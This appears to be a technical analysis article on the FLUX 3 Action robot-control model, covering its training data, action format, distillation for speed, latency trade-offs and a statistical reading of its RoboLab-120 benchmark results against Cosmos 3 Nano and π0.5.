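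The four sources differ in cost and in how closely they resemble robot control. A game can log every key press with the frame on screen, so its recordings are cheap and the actions are exact. A network can learn from these recordings how a view changes in response to a command, but not how to hold an egg.

Videos of human hands, which also helped DreamZero, show thousands of everyday tasks that nobody has demonstrated on a robot. Developers have to estimate the hands' movements from the footage before they can use it as action data.

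A handheld gripper is a robot gripper that a person carries, usually with a camera attached. The recording captures the scene from the gripper's point of view, along with the gripper's path and how far it is open. This data is much closer to what a robot needs, and collecting it doesn't require a robot. But a person's arm can reach places and angles that a robot's arm may not be able to.

Only the data from remote-controlled robots includes the commands a real machine received and the movements that followed. This data is also the most expensive to collect, since each hour of it requires a trained person and a working robot for an hour.

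### EE50, a shared format for actions

A network's output has a fixed length, but robots differ in how many numbers are needed to control them. The robot in the Self-Flow experiment needs seven, six for moving the arm and one for the gripper. A robot with two such arms needs fourteen, and one with separate fingers needs many more. Two robots that take the same number of values may also use them differently. If the third value bends an elbow on one robot and turns a wrist on another, their recordings give the network conflicting examples, and adding more robots can make the policy worse.

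Most of the fourteen embodiments therefore share one action space, which BFL calls EE50, according to Le Fil IA. It has 50 dimensions, so each action is a list of 50 numbers. Le Fil IA doesn't explain what each number encodes. "EE" usually stands for end effector, the hand or tool at the end of a robot's arm, so EE50 probably describes how hands move rather than how joints turn.

Describing actions as hand movements would suit the midtraining mix. "Move the hand two centimetres forward" means the same thing for a long arm and a short one, and each robot's own software can calculate the necessary joint movements. The description also works for a human hand or a handheld gripper, which have no robot joints. Fifty numbers are far more than a single arm needs, and could leave room for a second arm and individual fingers. Key presses in a game can't be described this way, which may be one reason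 some of the data uses a different format.

Developers usually fill the dimensions a robot doesn't need with a fixed value such as zero. According to the model card for *ImageWAM-FLUX.2-4B*, a policy built on an older BFL image model, the policy was originally trained in a shared 16-dimensional space called "ee16", but a UR3 robot needs only 14 numbers. Its developers left two dimensions empty and put the robot's joint values in the others without converting them to hand positions, so the policy had to learn the new meaning of those dimensions during finetuning. A shared format lets developers train a network on many robots together, but the network benefits most if each dimension also represents the same quantity on every robot.

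The values also need a common scale. A movement in metres and a rotation in degrees can differ by a factor of a thousand, and the larger numbers would dominate the loss. In their robot experiment, Chefer and colleagues rescaled the six movement values by the range that covers all but the most extreme 1% at each end. This keeps a few violent jerks in the recordings from squeezing all normal movements into a tiny part of the scale.

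### Finetuning on DROID

For the RoboLab results, BFL finetuned the model for the DROID set-up, which has a Robotiq gripper on the Franka arm, one camera on the wrist and two beside the scene. The DROID dataset contains about 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes. The positions of the two outside cameras vary across the dataset, so a policy can't rely on one fixed view of the table.

Finetuning has to teach the model which camera view is which, how this arm responds to commands, and how its human operators usually approached a task. The DROID recordings all come from real robots, but RoboLab's arm and objects are simulated, so the model also has to handle images that look different from its finetuning data.

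The Cosmos 3 Nano policy was also trained on DROID, so the gap between the two models on RoboLab comes more from their backbones, their earlier training and how each company used the data than from access to better recordings of this arm.

### How much does pretraining contribute?

Le Fil IA reports an ablation, an experiment that removed pretraining to measure its effect. A model trained only on DROID had a success rate below 1% on RoboLab, compared with 11.6% with pretraining. If BFL ran the full benchmark of 120 tasks with ten attempts at each, the model succeeded fewer than 12 times without pretraining and about 139 times with it, a difference too large to be due to chance.

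Le Fil IA doesn't specify whether "pretraining" means the backbone alone or includes the midtraining mix. It probably means the backbone alone, since the finished model, which went through every stage, scores about 42%. In that case, both models were trained on the same robot data, and the ablation isolates the effect of starting with FLUX 3's parameters.

A comparison with a network that had no pretraining does not isolate the effect of video. Such a network has to learn from DROID both what a cup looks like and how to pick one up, and pretraining on images and text would also have helped it learn what a cup looks like. To show that video is the better preparation, BFL would have to finetune a video backbone and an image-text backbone on the same data.

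A test of FLUX-mimic comes closer to that comparison. Air Street, an investor in Black Forest Labs, reports that mimic froze the backbones of FLUX-mimic and π0.5 and trained only the parts that produce actions. FLUX-mimic remained competitive, while π0.5, whose backbone learned from images and text, never completed the task. The FLUX 3 backbone apparently contained information about handling objects in a form that a small action decoder could use. But the models differ in more than their training data, and FLUX 3's pretraining included hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects. Neither experiment shows how much a robot can learn from general video alone.

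With only pretraining and DROID, the model scores 11.6%, about 31 points below the final model. That would rank it below π0.5 and DreamZero on the leaderboard. Midtraining most likely explains most of the gap, since it adds actions from many robots, people and situations, which the ablated model lacked. BFL may also have trained the final model for longer or with better settings.

DreamZero's result is a reason to take this second possibility seriously. DreamZero also uses a video backbone trained on DROID, and it scores 25.7%. If that version had no other robot training, such a model can score far above 11.6% without a midtraining stage like BFL's, although DreamZero has twice as many parameters as FLUX 3 Action.

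The stages probably also depend on each other. Midtraining on fourteen kinds of robot might be of little use to a network that has not yet learned to predict video, so it would be wrong to credit pretraining with 11 points and midtraining with 31. Separating their effects would require a score for a model midtrained without pretraining, which Le Fil IA does not report.

### What is public about the data

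Black Forest Labs finetuned FLUX 3 Action on DROID recordings, which are publicly available. In July, the company disclosed only the approximate number of hours of pretraining data and its two broad categories, general video and the handling of objects. It did not name the sources of the videos or explain the terms on which it had used them.

The Self-Flow paper describes its much smaller datasets in more detail. Chefer and colleagues used up to 200 million images with four captions each, 6 million videos chosen mainly for their motion, and 1 million ten-second audio clips. The audio comes from a public archive of music under Creative Commons licences. The images and videos come from BFL's internal research datasets, which outsiders can't examine.

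Le Fil IA names the kinds of data used in midtraining but not their amounts. The proportions would matter to anyone repeating this stage, because a mix of mostly game recordings would be fairly cheap to assemble, while one that relied on remote-controlled robots could take years to collect. Black Forest Labs says the finetuning recipe is as important as the weights, and it released its report to make the whole process transparent. Another team can repeat the finetuning with the weights and a public dataset such as DROID, but to repeat the pretraining it would need its own video collection on a similar scale.

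## How fast is it, and where does the speed come from?

There are two common ways to measure a policy's speed. Latency is the time from a call to the model until its answer. The real-time factor divides the computing time by the duration of the motion it produces:

$$\text{real-time factor} = \frac{\text{computing time per call}}{\text{seconds of motion per call}}$$

At a factor of 0.5, the computer needs half a second to compute each second of motion. Above 1, the robot has to pause between chunks.

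Black Forest Labs reports the real-time factors below for NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU. The latencies are calculated by multiplying each real-time factor by the seconds of motion per call. Cosmos 3 Nano returns 32 commands per call, according to Strands Labs, which makes software for running robot policies. Its row assumes 15 commands per second, the rate NVIDIA gives for a smaller Cosmos 3 policy on the DROID set-up.

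| Model | Number format | RoboLab success | Real-time factor | Motion per call | Latency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | FP8 | 42.24% | 0.048 | 2.13 s | 102 ms |
| FLUX 3 Action, step-distilled | FP8 | 37.92% | 0.015 | 2.13 s | 32 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | FP8 | 36.8% | 0.150 | 2.13 s | 320 ms |
| π0.5 | BF16 | 28% | 0.032 | 1.0 s | 32 ms |

The guidance-distilled checkpoint is about three times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano and succeeds more often. The step-distilled checkpoint is ten times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano and succeeds slightly more often.

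On this GPU, the step-distilled checkpoint and π0.5 each take about 32 milliseconds to predict a chunk of motion, but the step-distilled checkpoint's chunk is 2.13 times as long. It therefore needs less than half as much computing time per second of motion, and the longer chunk accounts for the whole advantage. If the robot carries out only the first second of each chunk and discards the rest, the step-distilled checkpoint's effective real-time factor is 0.032, the same as π0.5's.

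The real-time factor matters most to someone paying for GPUs. If calls could run back to back, one B200 could keep 66 robots moving with the step-distilled checkpoint, 31 with π0.5, 20 with the guidance-distilled checkpoint and six with Cosmos 3 Nano. For a single robot reaching for a moving object, latency matters more.

### Why world action models are slow

Two seconds of video from several cameras can fill thousands of tokens, even after compression, while the matching action chunk has only 32 commands. The network's attention layers compare every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples that part of the work. *UNITAS* (2026) reports that on an RTX 5090 D, a consumer GPU, Fast-WAM took 157 milliseconds per chunk when it predicted only actions and 580 milliseconds when it also generated the video.

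Some of those tokens contribute little to the movement. *Sparse-WAM* (2026) describes a method that drops part of the future video during sampling. With this method and some general software improvements, Cosmos 3 Nano ran 1.81 times as fast, while its success rate on RoboLab fell from 36.75% to 35.50%.

The model also has to process all these tokens again at every sampling step. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra GPUs can't run the steps in parallel. LingBot-VA, an open WAM, takes 25 steps for the video and another 50 for the actions. *Flash-WAM* (Akbari, Zhang et al., 2026) measured 8.1 seconds to generate one chunk on an L40S GPU. The chunk lasts 0.64 seconds, so generating it takes nearly 13 times as long as carrying it out.

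Classifier-free guidance, which pulls the output closer to the instruction, then doubles the cost of each step. During training, developers blank out the instruction in some of the examples, so the network also learns to predict without one. At each sampling step, the program runs the network once with the instruction $\ell$ and once with a blank, $\varnothing$, and combines the two predicted velocities:

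$$\hat{f} = f_\theta(y_t, t, o, \varnothing) + w\,\big[f_\theta(y_t, t, o, \ell) - f_\theta(y_t, t, o, \varnothing)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the effect of the instruction, and the guidance strength $w$ multiplies it. With $w=1$, the result is the ordinary prediction with the instruction. Suppose that, for one number in the output, the network predicts a velocity of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. At $w=3$, the guided velocity is $0.2 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.1$. In the red cup example, guidance favours futures in which the gripper goes to the small red cup over those that would be plausible for any arm at that table.

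The two passes don't depend on each other, so a developer can run them on two GPUs at once. Black Forest Labs objects that this raises hardware costs and still leaves WAMs slower than VLAs, because WAMs have larger networks. Cosmos 3 Nano, for example, has 4.85 times as many parameters as π0.5. NVIDIA divides those parameters between a "reasoner", which interprets the images and text, and a "generator", which produces the video and actions. Both have to run whenever the model generates anything.

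### Guidance distillation

Guidance distillation trains a network to predict the combined velocity directly. In the usual recipe, the original model acts as the teacher. For each noisy training example, the teacher runs twice and combines its predictions with the formula above. The student sees the same example and the instruction, runs once, and learns to match the result:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_{\text{student}}(y_t, t, o, \ell) - \hat{f}_{\text{teacher}}\big\|^2$$

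After training, the student follows the same sampling steps as the teacher with half the passes. This is the less demanding of the two distillations because the student doesn't have to compress several steps into one or generate anything the teacher couldn't.

FLUX 3 Action ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the base checkpoint, according to Le Fil IA. The speedup can be less than 2 times because some work, such as compressing the camera images, happens only once per call whether or not the model uses guidance.

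### Step distillation

The vase example showed that an ordinary model can't reliably go from noise to a finished movement in one step. But the only random part of the full procedure is the starting noise. If the teacher starts at 0.4, it always ends at +1, passing the vase on the right, and if it starts at −0.4, it always ends at −1, passing on the left. A student can therefore learn to jump from each start directly to the teacher's endpoint.

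"Step-distilled" covers several training methods, and results from other WAMs show how much the choice matters. Akbari and colleagues divide the methods into two families: those that teach the student to follow the teacher's path from each starting point, and those that teach it to produce outputs that resemble the teacher's as a whole but need not match them individually.

Consistency distillation belongs to the first family. From a noisy example $y_t$, the student predicts the clean endpoint:

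$$F_\theta(y_t, t) = y_t - t\,f_\theta(y_t, t)$$

The teacher then takes one small step from $y_t$ to a slightly cleaner $y_s$. A slowly updated copy of the student predicts the endpoint from $y_s$, and the student learns to predict the same endpoint from $y_t$. At zero noise, the example is already clean, so the endpoint is known. Near zero noise, the student therefore learns to match an almost certain prediction. Over many training steps, this agreement extends to higher noise levels, until the student can predict the endpoint from pure noise.

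Akbari and colleagues found that applying a standard version of this method to LingBot-VA's video and actions together reduced success on RoboTwin 2.0, the simulated two-arm benchmark, from 91.3% to 36.3% when the model used one step for video and one for actions. They traced the drop to the standard version's prediction formula, which multiplies the network's output by a factor that shrinks with the square of the noise level. As a result, the training signal almost disappears when little noise is left. At a noise level of 0.1, it is about ten times weaker than with the formula above.

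This does little harm to video, because training concentrates on high noise levels and a slightly wrong patch of table doesn't affect the task. It matters more for actions, which get their final corrections at low noise levels, because a gripper that is a centimetre off can miss the cup. Flash-WAM therefore keeps the standard version for video and uses the formula above for actions, so that their training signal shrinks only in proportion to the noise. The teacher's video steps include guidance, so the student also learns the guided result and needs only one pass.

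With this change, the single-step model succeeded in 81.4% of attempts on RoboTwin, and the time per chunk fell from 8.1 seconds to 347 milliseconds. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the single-step model succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts. LingBot-VA succeeded in 40 with its usual 13 steps, but in only 14 when the team cut the steps without distillation.

The loss was larger than average on longer tasks. In the standard RoboTwin scenes, single-step Flash-WAM scored about 7 points below its teacher on one-part tasks, 12 points below on two-part tasks, and 30 points below on three-part tasks. Small errors in one part can leave an object in an awkward position for the next.

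FLUX 3 Action lost 4.3 points when it went to a single step, about a tenth of the guidance-distilled checkpoint's successes. Flash-WAM also lost about a tenth of its teacher's successes, but the benchmarks and models differ too much to conclude that the two methods are equally good. BFL's figure is an average over 120 tasks, and the loss could be larger on long tasks, so the step-distilled checkpoint is worth testing on those before use.

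Cutting sampling to a single step can lower success rates much less when the model only has to generate actions. In *RealtimeWAM*, Lv, Du and colleagues (2026) distilled Fast-WAM, which samples actions in ten steps, into a one-step model. They combined consistency distillation with a second loss that compares the student's prediction with the endpoint of the teacher's ten-step path. Success on RoboTwin fell from 91.5% to 90.8%, whereas cutting the ten steps to one without distillation reduced it to 69.3%.

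Distillation removed nine-tenths of the steps, but the reported time per call on an H100 GPU fell only from 300 milliseconds to 66. Software changes cut it further to 12 milliseconds by sending work to the GPU in one batch, overlapping the video and action networks, and using faster routines for individual calculations.

### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers usually run models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses eight, so the GPU moves half as much data, and recent NVIDIA chips can do about twice as many multiplications per second in FP8 as in BF16.

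The drawback of FP8 is coarser rounding. Its most common version has only eight steps between 1 and 2, so 1.30 becomes 1.25. Software can reduce the error by giving each group of numbers a shared scale that makes full use of the few available values. It can also keep layers that are especially sensitive to rounding in 16 bits, an approach NVIDIA describes for the 4-bit format it used on FLUX.2, BFL's earlier image model.

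Rounding to FP8 seems to have little effect on FLUX 3 Action's success rate. Black Forest Labs (BFL) gives the step-distilled checkpoint's success rate as 37.92% in FP8 and quotes 38.3% elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.38 points. If the higher figure is for BF16, the difference is no larger than the standard error. FP8 doesn't always save time. BFL's FP8 comparison switches to BF16 for any model that runs faster that way. FP8 can be slower when converting the numbers takes more time than the faster multiplications save.

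π0.5 appears in BF16 throughout because BFL timed it only in that format. This makes the comparison on the B200 less even than it looks. If FP8 halved π0.5's computing time, its real-time factor would be 0.016, almost the same as the step-distilled checkpoint's, and its latency would be about half as long. A small model would probably gain less than that, but the step-distilled checkpoint's speed advantage over π0.5 could shrink considerably. Its lead of about ten points in success would remain, provided FP8 didn't change π0.5's score.

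### The setting behind "up to 3.95x faster"

Black Forest Labs' headline claim is that the base and guidance-distilled checkpoints of FLUX 3 Action are 1.52 to 3.95 times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano, depending on the GPU, with both models in FP8. The company tested the B200 and H200 data-centre GPUs, the RTX 6000 Pro workstation GPU and the RTX 5090 consumer GPU. The 3.95 times speedup must belong to the guidance-distilled checkpoint, which is the faster of the two. The figures in the table give a ratio of only 3.1 on the B200, so the highest speedup must come from one of the other three GPUs.

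The B200 figures also give a rough breakdown of the speedup over Cosmos 3 Nano. If guidance distillation made the model 1.8 to 2 times as fast on this GPU, the base checkpoint has a real-time factor of about 0.09 and is about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano, probably mainly because its network is smaller. Step distillation makes the model another 3.2 times as fast. Multiplied together, these three factors give the tenfold difference between Cosmos 3 Nano and the step-distilled checkpoint. Most of the speedup therefore comes from distillation, which other developers could apply to their own models.

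A speedup over an unoptimised model can also shrink once that model runs on efficient software, according to *Reflex* (2026). One method was reported to make WAMs 2.51 times faster, but *Reflex* estimates a speedup of at most 2.10 times on an optimised version of Fast-WAM. BFL measured its competitors' speed itself, so its ratios depend partly on how well it set up their models.

BFL reports that the step-distilled checkpoint generates each second of motion 1.34 to 2.28 times as fast as π0.5 on workstation and data-centre GPUs. Each call produces a longer chunk of motion than a π0.5 call, so these figures imply that a call takes about 7% less time than π0.5's at the upper end of the range and about 60% more at the lower end. The range doesn't cover consumer GPUs.

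When a policy runs on a separate machine from the robot, network delay adds to the model's latency. NVIDIA runs the Cosmos 3 Nano policy on a workstation with an RTX PRO 6000 beside the robot. The robot sends its camera images to the workstation over the network and receives action chunks back.

### What a long chunk costs

A policy can't respond to a change until it gets a new picture, so the worst moment for someone to move the red cup is just after the cameras have taken one. If the robot carries out $E$ seconds of each chunk, and a call takes $L$ seconds, the longest delay before the first corrected movement is

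$$\text{worst-case reaction time} = E + L$$

This assumes the computer prepares each chunk while the robot carries out the previous one. For complete chunks, the calculation gives about 2.2 seconds for either distilled version of FLUX 3 Action on a B200, 2.5 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 1.0 for π0.5. The 70 milliseconds that step distillation saves make little difference, because the robot spends nearly all of the 2.2 seconds finishing the previous chunk.

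The saving matters once the robot replans earlier. If it carries out only half a second of each chunk, it can react within about 0.6 seconds with the guidance-distilled checkpoint. Latency limits how short $E$ can be, because the computer can't start new chunks faster than it finishes them. At 15 commands per second, the robot can replan after every command with the step-distilled checkpoint, after every second command with the guidance-distilled one, and after every fifth with Cosmos 3 Nano. Replanning this often discards most of each chunk and keeps the computer busy about half the time with the step-distilled checkpoint, three-quarters of the time with the guidance-distilled one, and nearly all the time with Cosmos 3 Nano.

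Even a short delay can matter when the object is moving. An unrelated paper also called *RealtimeWAM* (2026) reports tests in which a Franka arm handled objects on a conveyor belt running at one metre per minute. The robot succeeded much less often when latency exceeded about 90 milliseconds, although the belt moves only 1.5 millimetres in that time. A policy can learn from demonstrations to anticipate the belt's steady motion, but the demonstrations probably don't include a delay like the computer's. The guidance-distilled checkpoint, at 102 milliseconds, would be just over this threshold, and the step-distilled checkpoint, at 32 milliseconds, would be well below it, but the threshold will vary with the task and belt speed.

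In those tests, the robot waited for each prediction before it moved again. Overlapping prediction with movement removes the pause. This saves little on a B200, because a robot using the guidance-distilled checkpoint would stand still for only about 5% of the time without overlap. It saves much more on slower hardware. NVIDIA reports that Cosmos 3 Edge, the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, takes 1.53 seconds per chunk on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. Each chunk covers 2.13 seconds of movement, so without overlap the arm would be still for about 42% of the time. With overlap, the next chunk is ready early and the arm keeps moving, although its worst-case reaction time is still about 3.7 seconds.

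Overlap also makes it harder to join one chunk smoothly to the next, partly because the model draws new random noise for each call. One chunk might start to pass a vase on the left and the next might go right. Lv and colleagues list several remedies. The program can give the model the commands the robot will carry out in the meantime, so that the new chunk continues from them. It can correct the robot's starting position to where the arm will be when the new chunk begins, or blend the end of the old chunk with the start of the new one. Blending needs some care, because averaging a path to the left of the vase with one to the right can send the arm into it.

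## What does first place on RoboLab-120 show?

All the success rates in the speed comparison come from one simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (*RoboLab*, 2026) designed it to test policies trained on data from real robots rather than in the simulator.

### The 120 tasks

The benchmark runs in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator, which calculates how objects move and draws what the cameras would see. Each task has a scene, an instruction and a condition that software can check, such as whether the cup is in the bin. The simulated arm, gripper and cameras copy the DROID set-up. A policy normally gets ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in total.

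Every task involves moving objects around a table. Scenes contain nine objects on average, and a task takes about two steps, according to Yang and colleagues. Each task is labelled visual, relational or procedural, and some have more than one label. Visual tasks require the policy to recognise a colour, a size or a kind of object, as in NVIDIA's example "Put the small red cup in the bin". Relational tasks involve counting, positions, or words such as "and" and "or", as in "Pick the orange or the lime and put it in the bowl". Procedural tasks involve stacking objects, turning them over or working out how to handle them. The leaderboard counts 84 visual, 42 relational and 22 procedural tasks, which add up to more than 120 because of this overlap.

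Yang and colleagues rate difficulty by adding the number of steps to a weight for the hardest skill involved:

$$\text{difficulty} = N_{\text{steps}} + \max(w_{\text{skill}})$$

The weight is 0 for recognising objects, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural reasoning, and 3 for turning objects over or handling moving ones. Tasks scoring up to 2 are simple, those scoring 3 or 4 are moderate, and the rest are complex. The red cup task scores 1. Turning several mugs upright and then stacking the red ones scores at least 5.

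### Why test a real-world policy in simulation?

In tests on a real robot arm, somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. At two minutes per attempt, testing one policy would take 40 hours, and another laboratory could not reproduce the exact object positions and lighting. A simulator can repeat the same scenes for every policy.

Simulated benchmarks usually test policies in the same simulator they trained in. Yang and colleagues criticise LIBERO for this, because its training and test scenes are nearly identical, so a high score may show only that the policy has memorised the setting. In their own experiments, they tested policies finetuned only on real DROID recordings. The tasks also go beyond those recordings, since only 68 of the 99 object words in RoboLab-120's instructions appear in DROID's.

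This design prevents one kind of memorisation, but a simulated score is useful only if it predicts performance on real robots. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab with RoboArena, where volunteers test pairs of policies on real robot arms. RoboArena turns the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The four policies scored on both benchmarks ranked in the same order on each.

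With only four policies, there are 24 possible rankings, so two unrelated benchmarks would produce the same ranking about 4% of the time. The scores had a correlation of 0.68, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a third of the time. All four policies were VLAs, and three came from Physical Intelligence.

DreamZero, a WAM, is an exception to the pattern. It ranks near the top of RoboArena but below π0.5 on RoboLab, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. DreamZero also beat π0.5 in its developers' own tests on a real Franka arm. RoboLab may underrate some WAMs, perhaps because simulated images differ from the real video that their backbones learned to predict. One model isn't enough to establish that, but it makes RoboLab a less certain guide to how FLUX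 3 Action compares with a VLA.

Yang and colleagues also changed the conditions in two easy tasks with a banana. π0.5 still succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts with different lighting and in 85% with different backgrounds, but its success rate fell to 60% when they moved the wrist camera. A somewhat artificial-looking scene may therefore reduce success less than a camera in the wrong place.

RoboLab covers only part of what people want a robot arm to do. Its objects are rigid, so it doesn't test cloth, cables or bags, and few of its tasks depend on precise force control.

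### The leaderboard since September

FLUX 3 Action was in first place when Black Forest Labs released it. By early December, five newer entries had passed it on NVIDIA's leaderboard:

| Policy | Type | Success rate | Place in September | Place in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | – | 1 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | – | 2 |
| Lakeside | World model | 51.0% | – | 3 |
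| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | – | 4 |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2% | – | 5 |
| **FLUX 3 Action** | WAM | 42.9% | 1 | 6 (tied) |
| OASIS WAM | WAM with a vision-language model | 39.0% | 2 | 7 (tied) |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 36.8% | 3 | 8 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 6 | 11 (tied) |
| DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% | 7 | 12 |

FLUX 3 Action shares sixth place with Cosmic, which had seven fewer successes and combines a conventional motion planner with pretrained models. NVIDIA's table has no column for open weights, so it doesn't show whether FLUX 3 Action is still the best open-weights policy.

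BiMind v0.5's result weakens Black Forest Labs' September argument that WAMs succeed more often and that VLAs' only advantage is being cheaper to run. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA with 8 billion parameters, about the size of FLUX 3 Action, and succeeds more often than any WAM in the table. Praxis-1, the only WAM ahead of FLUX 3 Action, has almost four times as many parameters, and its lead of 40 successes in 1,200 attempts is small enough that it could be due to chance.

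AMP1's score shows that most of the tasks are solvable in the simulator, so impossible tasks can't account for most of FLUX 3 Action's failures. The comparison isn't entirely even, because AMP1 also appears to use depth images, which show how far away each point is. AMP1's score is so high that the benchmark has little room left to distinguish future systems. NVIDIA designed RoboLab so that people could add new tasks when the old ones became too easy, and that may soon be necessary.

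Earlier in the year, NVIDIA's staff ran all the evaluations themselves, which is the best protection against cheating, according to the blog post on leaderboards. NVIDIA later opened the leaderboard to submissions, but has paused them while it revises the process. The tasks are public, so a developer can test many versions of a model on them and submit the best one. That would inflate the score somewhat, even if the model never trained in the simulator.

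### Which checkpoint scored 42.92%?

Black Forest Labs reports several success rates that can appear to describe the same model. The leaderboard figure of 42.92% comes from one full run of the benchmark, with 515 successes in 1,200 attempts. The guidance-distilled checkpoint averages 42.2% (42.24% before rounding), with a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, meaning that chance typically moves the measured average by about that much.

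The leaderboard entry is most likely a single run of the guidance-distilled checkpoint, which BFL recommends when success matters most. The entry is 0.7 points above that checkpoint's average, and a single run can easily score that much higher. The base checkpoint is also possible, since its success rate is only slightly lower. The step-distilled checkpoint is very unlikely, because its average is more than four points below the leaderboard score.

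The step-distilled checkpoint also has two published figures, 38.3% and 37.92%, but they are close enough to treat as the same result.

### How much of the lead could be luck?

Suppose that every attempt had the same chance of success, $p$, and that no attempt affected another. The standard error of a success rate from $n$ attempts would then be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.429 \times 0.571}{1200}} \approx 0.014$$

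or 1.4 percentage points. Cosmos 3 Nano succeeded 441 times in 1,200 attempts, which gives nearly the same error. The error of the gap between the two models combines both:

$$\sqrt{1.43^2 + 1.39^2} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

FLUX 3 Action leads by 6.2 points. If the models were equally good at these tasks, chance would produce a gap this wide in only about one comparison in 500. The size of the lead is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points.

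The step-distilled checkpoint's lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is only 1.2 to 1.5 points. BFL measured its own checkpoint precisely, but the figure for Cosmos 3 Nano comes from a single run with an error of up to 1.4 points. BFL's statement that this checkpoint outperforms every other open policy is therefore unproven. The evidence supports the more modest claim that the checkpoint succeeds about as often as Cosmos 3 Nano while needing about a tenth of the computing time on a B200.

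BFL's error of 0.36 points is about a quarter of what the formula gives for 1,200 attempts, so the company must have run the benchmark several times. The unrounded average of 42.24% is further evidence of this, because no whole number of successes out of 1,200 gives that figure. It takes at least six full runs to produce it.

The error also gives a rough upper limit. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of attempts, so if all tasks were equally hard, BFL would have needed about 16 full runs. But the tasks differ, and every run uses the same ones. If a policy always succeeded at some tasks and never at the others, every run would give the same score, with no random variation at all. In general, if task $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and $p$ is the average over all tasks, then

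$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i$$

The first term on the right is luck within a task, which changes from run to run. The second is the difference in difficulty between tasks, which stays the same. If each made up half of the total, about eight runs would be enough to bring the error to 0.36.

Those repeated runs show how reliably the model scores 42% on these 120 tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would score on 120 others. With the same half-and-half split, a different set of similar tasks would typically move the score by about three points, however many times BFL repeated each task. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing the two models, because both face the same tasks, but calculating how much would require their results on each task.

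### Where the lead comes from

NVIDIA's leaderboard also gives success rates by difficulty and skill:

| Tasks | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos 3 Nano | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (64) | 49.1% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Moderate (39) | 39.2% | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Complex (17) | 28.2% | 25.3% | 13.5% |
| Relational (42) | 49.5% | 49.3% | 33.8% |
| Visual (84) | 35.6% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Procedural (22) | 35.9% | 27.3% | 21.8% |

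FLUX 3 Action's lead over Cosmos 3 Nano comes entirely from visual tasks. On the 36 tasks without a visual label, Cosmos 3 Nano succeeded 222 times and FLUX 3 Action 216 times, out of 360 attempts each. Simple tasks account for 54 of FLUX 3 Action's 74 extra successes overall. On moderate and complex tasks, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

This suggests that FLUX 3 Action is better at matching words such as "small" and "red" to the right object, but not necessarily at moving it. That would make sense, since its backbone comes from a company that specialises in generating pictures from text. But visual tasks may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how crowded the table is. FLUX 3 Action leads π0.5 in every category.

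The lead doesn't show that BFL's network design is better either. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes two Cosmos 3 policies finetuned with the same recipe, data and computing power. One started from the base checkpoint and scored 28.1% on RoboLab. The other started from a checkpoint already trained on action data from several domains and scored 36.8%. That 8.7-point difference is larger than FLUX 3 Action's lead over Cosmos 3 Nano. The earlier training on actions is at least as plausible an explanation as the architecture, which NVIDIA credits. It would also fit the large role midtraining seems to play in FLUX 3 Action.

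### How attempts fail

RoboLab automatically records when a robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or hits an object with the gripper. It also gives partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object and carrying it over the target. Failed attempts by π0.5 earned 21% of the available credit on average, and 35% on complex tasks. The policy often starts correctly but doesn't finish. For Cosmos 3 Nano, the leaderboard figures imply an average of about 24% for failed attempts. The leaderboard has no partial scores for FLUX 3 Action, so it is unclear whether the model nearly completes most of the tasks it fails.

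Success rates also vary widely within skill categories. π0.5 succeeded in 66% of attempts at counting tasks but only 21% of attempts at tasks about positions, although both are classed as relational. It succeeded in 10% of attempts at tasks that require working out how to handle an object.

Vague instructions cause further failures. Yang and colleagues wrote each instruction in three versions. These were a standard one, such as "Put the onion in the wood bowl", a vaguer one that only mentions a vegetable, and a more detailed one. With vague instructions, π0.5's overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. In one scene, π0.5 took 9 seconds to carry out "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20 seconds when the instruction left out "all" and the bin. It never finished when the instruction was "Empty the grey bin". FLUX 3 Action's 42.9% is for the standard wording, so users who phrase their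 requests loosely can expect a lower success rate.

The software checks only the required result, so it can count an attempt as a success even when the robot also does something the user didn't want. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the robot had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It did so but also threw in an orange, and the attempt still counted.

The leaderboard also measures how the arm moves. FLUX 3 Action's gripper averages 7.4 centimetres per second, slightly faster than Cosmos 3 Nano's and well above π0.5's 5.4. Its movements are smoother than both rivals'. This can matter to someone working beside the arm, but it doesn't affect the success rate.

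### What a 43% success rate means for a user

A robot that fails more than half the time can't work unattended. Given three unrelated instructions, each with a 43% chance of success, it would complete all three about 8% of the time.

Retrying can help if a person or another program notices the failure. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance, the robot would succeed within two attempts 67% of the time and within three 81% of the time. Real gains would be smaller, since a policy that doesn't recognise an object will probably miss it again. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder, for example by knocking a cup off the table.

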